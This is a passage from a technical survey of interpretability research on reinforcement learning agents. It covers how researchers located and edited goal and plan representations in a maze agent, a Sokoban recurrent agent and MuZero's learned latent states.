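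### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The mouse's network is convolutional, so it slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, and each number in the grid corresponds to a region of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places. In 11 of them, positive activations appeared where the cheese was and moved when it moved.

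This alone is weak evidence of what the network learned, because the cheese is visible in the input. A probe on the raw pixels could probably find it too, as with the paddle in Breakout. The more important question is whether the agent uses these channels to decide where to go.

To test this, Mini and colleagues used a form of activation patching called resampling. They ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 channels from that run into the run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even though the walls differ. Copying them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

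Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. Even channels that encoded the cheese's position perfectly would not give 100% and 0%, because both cheese positions may lie along the same branch, and the agent may be heading for the corner anyway. But the 11% means the channels also encode information other than the cheese's position.

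Another comparison is less flattering. Mini and colleagues measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position matters for the cheese channels and not for the others. However, about 70% of the effect of resampling the cheese channels remains when the cheese is in the same place. The average may understate the cheese's role, since its position hardly affects which way to go in most corridors.

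### Moving the goal with one activation

Mini and colleagues then wrote a goal into the network by hand. They picked a target in the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged, and the later layers computed the action as usual. With this edit applied at every step, the agent often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese. The edit marks a small area rather than an exact square, because the 16 by 16 grid covers a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares.

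To measure success, they calculated how likely the agent was to follow the shortest route to the target. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps would make distant targets look worse just because they need more steps, so they took the geometric mean. If the route has $t$ steps and the agent gives the correct action at step $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the *normalised path probability* is

$$P = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t\right)^{1/t}.$$

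Suppose a target is three steps away and the agent takes the correct steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It follows the whole route with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216$. The cube root of this is 0.6, so the route scores the same as one on which every step has a probability of 0.6.

On 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

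An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would follow a ten-step route without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. It could still arrive more often than that, because it can recover from a wrong move. The scores include squares that the agent would have passed on its way to the corner without any edit. Editing raised the probability of reaching targets both near that route and far from it, but those far from it remained harder to reach.

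### Copies that the edit misses

Mini and colleagues take the gap between the effects of the edits and those of real cheese as a sign that the network also tracks the cheese elsewhere. Real cheese changes every record of its position, whereas an edit to 11 channels leaves any other record indicating that there is no cheese in the maze. Editing more channels also worked better than strengthening the edit to one channel, which fits this explanation. But the edits are also too crude to reproduce the pattern that real cheese produces, since they use a single high number, so some of the gap might remain even if the researchers had found every record.

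They also tried removing the cheese from the activations. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference in activations while the agent moved. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in most of the examples they show, it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead had no effect.

This suggests that the difference mostly represents where the cheese is, not how much the agent wants it. A stronger desire for cheese should have made the agent seek it more often, whereas marking visible cheese a second time adds no information. Also, the difference from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

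Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already found evidence of such copies in a different CoinRun agent. They looked for directions in the activations that affected the network's estimate of success, and found some that responded to particular objects, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. They then blinded the agent to one kind of object by changing the activations at every position in the image just enough to make their component along that object's direction zero.

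Hilton and colleagues made this edit permanent by building it into the weights of the next layer. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage of levels it failed because of each hazard.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blinded to buzzsaws | Blinded to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
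| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Several or other causes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The edits are highly selective. Their one clear side effect, more collisions with enemies moving right, may arise because enemies can change direction. But the buzzsaw edit only partly blinds the agent, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit caused only about 39% of the extra failures that real invisibility did. Repeating the edit raised this share to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered.

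The variety of the training levels may affect whether researchers can find such directions. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. They accepted 70% to 96% of the features when the agent had trained on 100,000 levels, but only 6% to 23% when it had trained on 300. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess which agent they were looking at. Still, the result may help explain why Mini and colleagues, whose agent had trained on 100,000 mazes, could find the cheese channels by eye.

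### Agents with several goals

Channels can be harder to interpret in an agent with more than one goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent for Heist, another maze game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening locks on the way to a gem. In the first layer, some channels specialised in the blue key, the red key or the gem. In later layers, individual channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths.

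The researcher then removed the locks and put each object in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze. The unedited agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time. Nothing about the number 4.8 indicates "green", so the researcher had to find it by trying many values. At that layer, the same method sent the agent to the red key at most 52% of the time.

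Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms worked better, and the agent always went to the remaining one. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. The edited variable therefore seems to indicate which places are worth visiting, not which object is there. These results come mostly from one version of one small network.

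As described earlier, editing activations failed to change the goals of an agent that plays Craftax. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports more success with editing the agent's weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's 5 million weights into the original. The original then did as well as the copy at the new task. However, each task needed its own weights, so there was still no single goal variable that a researcher could set to any target. The researcher suspects that the transplants strengthened particular reflexes rather than redirecting any long-term reasoning.

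### Does the mouse plan a route?

As with the Pong paddle, a change in the mouse's action after an edit doesn't show that it plans, because it might only be following a reactive rule such as "at a fork, take the branch towards the cheese if it is close".

The agent's choices at decision squares give some evidence that it follows reactive rules. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict these choices, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps to reach it. A good planner should use only the number of steps, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. But the number of steps also helped predict the choices, so the agent responds to the layout of the corridors too. Leaving out either distance lowered prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point.

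Mini and colleagues moved the goal inside the network. Unlike researchers who studied a Sokoban agent, they did not look for a planned route to edit.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

In other experiments, transformers read a maze as text and write out the route. The text lists the connected pairs of neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start and the target. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the activations at the marker just before the route. In the best network, the probes recovered the walls of the entire maze from this one vector with more than 90% accuracy, although that figure includes the outer walls, which never change.

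On 6 by 6 test mazes, 99.2% of the network's routes reached the target, but only 84.0% avoided going through a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they couldn't show that the network used the map that their probes decoded.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran that test on two larger transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer. In Terry, they found one feature for each connection between squares. In Stan, each connection had its own feature but also shared a general one with all the others. They suggest that earlier edits with linear probes failed on networks like Stan because pushing activations along a probe's single direction would also change the shared feature.

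Spies and colleagues added a connection by raising its feature to a high value and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They then checked whether the network's route fit the altered maze. Adding connections worked more often than removing them; in Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals in none.

Stan's failures are weak evidence about removal, though, because the researchers tested removals on mazes with one more connection than Stan had seen in training, and Stan couldn't solve such mazes even without an edit. It could sometimes use an extra connection when they added it directly to the activations, so its map could hold more connections than it could handle as text. Terry didn't have this problem with longer mazes, so its results are better evidence that removal is harder. This may be because information about the removed connection survives elsewhere in the network,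 as information about buzzsaws seems to in CoinRun.

With the mouse, subtracting the cheese worked and adding it did not. The failed addition only repeated the position of cheese that was already there, whereas adding a connection gives the transformer new information, so the two results need not conflict. When Mini and colleagues used the +5.5 edit to mark a new position, the mouse often went to it.

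The transformer edits are also slightly better evidence that the network looks ahead. A new connection can make a different branch the right choice several squares before the route reaches that connection, so the network may have to consider distant parts of the maze. However, Spies and colleagues edited the map rather than a planned route, and the network writes its route one square at a time. It may work out the whole route before writing the first square, or only enough of it to choose the next square.

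## A Sokoban agent: plans for pushing boxes

Researchers have edited a planned route inside the Sokoban agent's network, which nobody did with the maze agent. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The version in these experiments has an 8 by 8 grid, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way.

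The player can push boxes but can't pull them. A box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in a corridor can seal off everything behind it, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. A player who always makes the push that looks best at the moment will lose many levels. Working out whether a level has a solution is also hard for computers in general, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

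### An agent without a world model

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for each step. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a predictor of the next board nor a search algorithm. Yet it behaves as if it planned. For example, it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Elaborate rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

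The agent trained for 250 million steps and then solved 97.3% of new levels. It has three layers, each with a memory of 8 by 8 positions and 32 activations per position, so every square of the board has its own place in the memory. Each layer updates a position mainly from that position and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move (each run is called a tick) and carries its memory over to the next move.

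The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning requires an explicit world model, which would exclude this agent. Bush and colleagues therefore use a looser definition, in which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and uses the evaluations to help choose what it does.

### Two arrows on every square

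Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Unlike the owner of a square in Othello, these variables describe the future, so the researchers can label them only after watching the agent finish the level.

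A linear probe predicts each variable from the 32 activations at the matching position, or from those in the 3 by 3 patch around it. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting that label. The table therefore gives the average of the $F_1$ scores for the five labels. The control is the same kind of probe applied to the raw board.

| Variable and probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
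|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one position | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's direction, 3 by 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box's direction, one position | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box's direction, 3 by 3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-position control is very weak, because its probe is given information about only one square. The 3 by 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. The scores also rose during training, so the network's architecture alone can't explain them. Both variables therefore count as located.

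Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's whole memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be a map of directions, with no explicit order of events.

### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, where they mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. At the start of a level, the paths are incomplete. Some grow forward from a box, others backward from a target until they meet a path from a box, and several can grow during the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, which suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

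The arrows also change as if the agent were evaluating its plans. In one level, the first plan pushes a box down a short corridor to a target, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another, two paths lead to the same target at first, and then one switches to a free target. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make such changes easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

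Results on unfamiliar boards were mixed. The arrows connected boxes to targets even on boards without the agent, although in some of these levels the plan later disappeared. The agent found another route when the researchers added a wall across its planned one, but sometimes kept to the old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

Extra time improves the agent's plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gives it 15 more ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better. They also built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box next to a target at its entrance. The tempting first push puts the second box on its target and seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.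 This would be expected if a path has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found that it sometimes gains time to plan on its own, by walking in circles before a push it can't undo. Its decoded plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times.

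### Editing the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows guide the agent by editing its memory, much as Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT. They added the probe's vector for a label, such as "right" or "never", at the matching square. They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box can reach a target by a short or a long route. The unedited agent takes the short route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

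In one of the box levels, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can take a short route or a long one. After four steps without an edit, the decoded arrows follow the short route. Bush and colleagues then replay the level with two edits. They add the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. Because the long route begins with a push to the right, they also add the "right" vector to the fourth box's starting square until the box leaves it. After four steps of the edited run, the arrows follow the long route.

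The edit specified only the first push of that route, so the network filled in the remaining arrows. These new arrows, on squares the researchers didn't touch, show that the edit changed the rest of the plan. The arrow on the edited square is little evidence of this, since its vector came from the probe.

The table gives the percentage of successful edits, averaged over five separately trained probes. As a control, Bush and colleagues used random vectors of similar length.

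| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and results varied widely between sets. Disturbing the squares of the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid them. The contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer, at 80.6% against 4.1%.

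Much of the effect on the agent's own route comes from the "never" vectors. Without them, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. An edit that marks squares as closed shows less control than one that sets a new direction, so the box edits are the better evidence.

Another experiment used 200 levels that the agent couldn't solve without extra time, each with a tempting push at a corridor's entrance. Bush and colleagues added an arrow to the target at the entrance, indicating that the agent would later step there on its way in. Although this edit contained no instruction about the box, at the right strength in the second layer it often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. A simple reflex that turns an arrow into a move can't easily explain this, because the push that changed was on a different square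 from the arrow.

### Edits on harder levels

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues objected that such handmade levels are simple, and tested edits on a standard set of hard levels. Adding the probe's weights didn't work well enough on these levels, so they used a more careful edit. It raises the probe's reading for the chosen direction to at least a set value and brings the readings for the other labels to zero.

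Changing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The change often failed when the new push would trap a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and required only that one of them work without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own direction gave rates of 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent usually returned to a better plan when they stopped editing its memory. They had changed only the current square, so the rest of the memory still supported the old route. Later layers in Othello-GPT can similarly restore a flipped disc. In the Sokoban agent, though, some of this resistance to edits may be useful, since a planner should reject a push that ruins the level.

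### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the agent without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and found that many directly represent one direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will move right. They call 59 channels *path channels*, of which 20 concern boxes, 10 concern the agent and 29 combine several directions.

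Some path channels represent roughly the next ten steps and others represent later ones. This lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then moves to a short-term one.

The network builds paths with its convolutional filters, or kernels. As a simplified example, suppose a row of squares has a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. Pushing the box there means pushing it right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network first activates the "right" channel at the box and next to the target, on squares 2 and 6. If $a_x$ is the activation on square $x$, the kernels then do roughly this:

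$$a_x \leftarrow a_x + f\,a_{x-1} + b\,a_{x+1} .$$

The positive weight $f$ extends a path forward and $b$ extends it backward. One update activates squares 3 and 5, and a second activates square 4, which completes the path. The formula would also activate square 7, beyond the last push, and square 1, behind the box. In the real network, negative contributions from targets, boxes and walls prevent these extra activations.

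Other kernels let a path turn, for instance by activating the "down" channel next to a path in the "right" channel. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths run straight until something stops them.

The same kernels can remove a path that leads to a dead end. A wall puts a negative activation at the end of the path, and the formula passes it back one square at a time. This weakens the path until another route from an earlier junction can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the stronger route prevails.

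The team tested these parts by changing them:

- *Path channels.* Erasing what the path channels remembered from earlier moves, and keeping only what the network could recompute from the previous board, reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't due only to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.
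- *Dead ends.* In one large level, a path growing from the target ran into a wall, faded and gave way to the correct route. When the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same change stopped a path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.
- *Competition.* In a level with two equally good routes, one normally disappears within a few steps. With the connections between the two directions removed, both stayed active.
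- *Extension.* On boards much larger than those in training, paths faded before they reached their destination. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 raised the largest solvable zigzag level from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. Stronger multipliers could make the plan loop or become chaotic.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed single actions by editing the channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The figures for the agent are low because the agent channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that collect the next action worked almost every time, but those channels come just before the output and contain no plan beyond the next move.

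They say the probes scored lower because a probe also uses channels that merely correlate with the plan. Bush and colleagues had found a related mismatch in a nine-layer DRC agent, where edits to a box's route worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, although the probes were slightly more accurate in the eighth.

### What is still unexplained

The 2025 account leaves 21 channels unlabeled and doesn't explain how the agent decides which box to push next. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box for a few steps, switching to another and then coming back, but nobody has found the mechanism that times the switch. Moving the agent one square or slightly altering an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

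Four more separately trained networks of the same design developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. Other designs are less well understood. Bush and colleagues found both variables in an ordinary convolutional network without memory, and editing them worked there too. They also report preliminary evidence from a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Both games take place on grids where each square affects mainly its neighbours, which suits this kind of network and probe. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, report planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that forage in a more open-ended world.

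Choosing what to probe for is a large part of the work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the published answer. Du and Chung had divided the study by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the group recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. It did better on probing than on edits, and it didn't find that plans grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. The original study may have been in the language models' training data, but the other systems used some of the same models, so memory alone can't explain the difference.

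### Does it plan with a world model?

The agent probably plans, by Bush and colleagues' definition. The weakest part of their case was the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which relied on examples of plans changing for the better. The later experiments on dead ends fill much of that gap, because they identify the signal that removes a bad path and show that the path survives when the signal is reversed.

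Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define planning more strictly, as interacting with a simulator or a world model to choose actions. They call DRC an "implicit planning" agent, meaning that it behaves as if it planned. Chung and Krueger also co-wrote the study with the looser definition, so the two definitions reflect different purposes more than a disagreement between researchers.

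The stricter definition reflects a real difference between the arrows and a simulator, which can take any action and return what would follow. The arrows predict only what this agent is going to do, so a researcher can't use them to find out what would happen after a push the agent isn't considering. A network might even learn to draw good routes directly from the board without predicting anything about the boxes.

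Bush and colleagues reply that the memory represents future actions together with the consequences that matter, such as where boxes will go and which targets they will fill, and so serves as a world model. The kernels strengthen this reply. The one for "right" activates the next square to the right because that is where a pushed box would be, and walls cancel moves the game forbids. These are rules about how actions change the board, and the network applies them to squares that no box has reached yet. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a transition model. They seem to be only part of one, since nobody has found a prediction of the whole next board.

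The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg can't settle the matter because it leaves out actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) can't settle it either. It proves that the environment's rules can be worked out from the choices of an agent that performs well enough on many goals. But the proof doesn't recover the model the agent uses to choose actions, and the Sokoban agent has only one kind of goal.

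In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the agent searches, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the agent compares plans this way, though they had little confidence in this negative result. The 2025 study did find competing routes in the memory at the same time, but the agent seems to choose between them largely by which one connects first.

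An experiment with two routes, one needing 13 pushes and the other 7, shows this. The researchers started the network's memory with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each, and the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. Normally the shorter route connects first, so the agent appears to compare lengths.

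This also bears on the 2025 study's larger claim that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the activations in the path channels as a rough measure of how good each move is. The activations carry information about good and bad outcomes along a route, but they don't include the penalty for each step that is part of the training reward. The agent fits a broad definition of a mesa-optimizer better than a strict one that requires comparing plans by their value.

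The Sokoban results still go further than the look-ahead experiments on Leela, where researchers disrupted a future move but didn't replace it with another. In Sokoban, researchers set part of a future route, the rest of the plan changed to fit, and the agent followed it. So researchers can find and edit the variables, and the agent uses them to plan, at least in the looser sense of planning. The main reservation is that editing is less reliable on hard levels.

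### Predicting what different agents will do

If an agent's activations contain a plan, they should help an observer predict the agent's next moves. Chung and colleagues compared four kinds of agent in Sokoban. MuZero plans by running a fixed tree search with a learned world model. Thinker also has a learned world model, but it learns how to plan with it. DRC is the agent described above, and IMPALA is a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

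A separately trained network predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current board and action, the network was right 40% of the time for MuZero. Adding the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most raised this to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA improved accuracy only moderately.

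DRC and IMPALA gave similar results, so this test can't detect a hidden plan. Chung and colleagues point out that activations might help because they contain a plan or because they describe the board in a more convenient form. The probes and edits of Bush and colleagues support the first explanation for DRC. They also suggest that DRC's plan helps less than MuZero's because a map of arrows doesn't specify which box the agent will push first. Chung and colleagues' DRC agent had also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the one Bush and colleagues studied.

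Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a blue square that had no effect on the game within the next five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, perhaps because their training didn't require them to represent the square. The plans of MuZero and Thinker did help, because the researchers had trained these agents' world models to predict the whole picture.

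Training a separate world model and running the agent inside it worked better for DRC and IMPALA. When the world model was accurate, these simulations predicted the two agents' actions even better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans predicted theirs. But when the researchers made the world models less accurate, for example by shrinking them, predictions from the simulations generally worsened more than predictions from the plans. A simulated agent may behave strangely on a board it has never seen, whereas MuZero's search can still choose sensible moves from a distorted board if it predicts rewards and values well.

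## MuZero: states learned for search

MuZero plans by design, because it searches a tree of latent states, whereas researchers had to show that the Sokoban agent plans. The contents of MuZero's states are learned in training, and it is not yet known whether they include separate variables for separate objects, such as a stone or a ball, that a researcher could find and change.

### Three functions

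MuZero is the successor to AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator of the game. The simulator works out the position after each move, lists the legal moves and recognises the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with a network that has three parts:

- The *representation function* $h$ turns recent observations into the first latent state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$.
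- The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and computes the reward and the next latent state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The *prediction function* $f$ takes a latent state and computes a probability for each action and an estimate of the total future reward, called the value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

The superscript is the number of predicted steps. MuZero considers the moves "up, up, down" in Pong by encoding the screen once and applying $g$ three times, without predicting a screen. For Atari games, the latent state is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. For board games, the grid is the size of the board, so every square has its own cell.

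### What training rewards

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position and applies $g$ for $K = 5$ steps with the actions that the agent really took. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the loss

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real one, $u$. The second compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, with later rewards counting for less. The third term compares the predicted action probabilities with $\pi$, the share of the search that went to each action. The last term penalises large weights.

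No term in MuZero's loss compares the latent state with the board or the screen. If the network predicts the ball in the wrong place, the loss rises only if that error makes a prediction of reward, value or action worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, so that the network could represent whatever helps it plan.

### Searching the tree

MuZero's version of Monte Carlo tree search starts at $s^0$ and runs 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. On the way down the tree, it chooses at each state $s$ the action $a$ with the highest

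$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right).$$

$Q$ is the action's average result so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$, the policy prior, is the probability $f$ assigned to the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. With $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the bracket stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size.

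Suppose the search has tried "up" 12 times and "down" 4 times, with average results of 0.6 and 0.5 and priors of 0.6 and 0.4. "Up" scores $0.6 + 0.6 \times \frac{4}{13} \times 1.25 = 0.83$, and "down" scores $0.5 + 0.4 \times \frac{4}{5} \times 1.25 = 0.90$. The search tries "down" next, despite its lower average, because it has tried "down" fewer times.

When the search reaches an action it has not tried, $g$ creates the new latent state and $f$ evaluates it. The search then updates $Q$ using both this evaluation and the predicted rewards along the path.

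Finally, MuZero picks a real action with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. If the search had tried "up" 12 times and the other action 4 times, the agent would choose "up" 75% of the time at $T = 1$ and 90% of the time at $T = 0.5$. During training on Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.25, so that the agent chose the most-tried action more often.

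MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can check them against the real game. Deeper in the tree, the search can place a stone on an occupied square or continue after the game has ended. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set new records for the average and median scores on 57 Atari games.

### Models that agree only on value

A model that supports good planning may leave out much of the game. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise with the standard one-step calculation of value,

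$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \right],$$

where the policy $\pi$ picks the action $A$, the model supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $S'$, $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both, for every policy and function in the sets. Larger sets leave fewer equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the game remains.

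In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues use a weaker condition that is still enough for planning: the model must give the right total future reward for each policy. Many different models can meet this condition even when it covers every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real game. One such model, of a small world of four connected rooms, allowed diagonal moves that the real world forbids, but its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value. Grimm and colleagues also showed, under simplifying assumptions, that MuZero's loss limits the error only for the policy the agent currently follows, which requires still less of the model.

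For example, suppose a player stands at the left end of a corridor three squares long. A coin at the right end is worth 1 point and ends the game. A lamp on the wall may be on or off, but affects nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the positions with the lamp on and with it off compare as follows.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | right | right |
| Reward for moving right twice | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 |
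| Value | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every other sequence of moves also brings the same rewards in both positions, so MuZero can give them the same latent state without increasing its loss. If it does, no probe can tell from that state whether the lamp is on, and no edit to the state can switch the lamp off. The blue square in Chung and colleagues' Sokoban test was similar, but their version of MuZero had to predict it as part of the picture.

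A model can also fail to represent relevant objects separately. In a simplified Pong, the right move might depend only on how far the ball is above or below the paddle. The right move is then the same whether the ball is in row 5 and the paddle in row 3, or the ball is in row 6 and the paddle in row 4. A model that merges these positions keeps the difference between the rows but not the rows themselves. Editing its state to raise the ball by one row would be the same as editing it to lower the paddle by one row.

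The loss permits such mergers but doesn't require them, so the theory doesn't determine what a trained network contains. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a latent state can support good decisions without being easy to interpret or divided into separate causes.

### Encoded and predicted states

The root of the search tree is a state encoded by $h$, and every other state in the tree comes from $g$. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, compared the two kinds of state in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position and velocity fully describe the situation. The latent state had only four numbers, so they could draw most of its variation in three dimensions.

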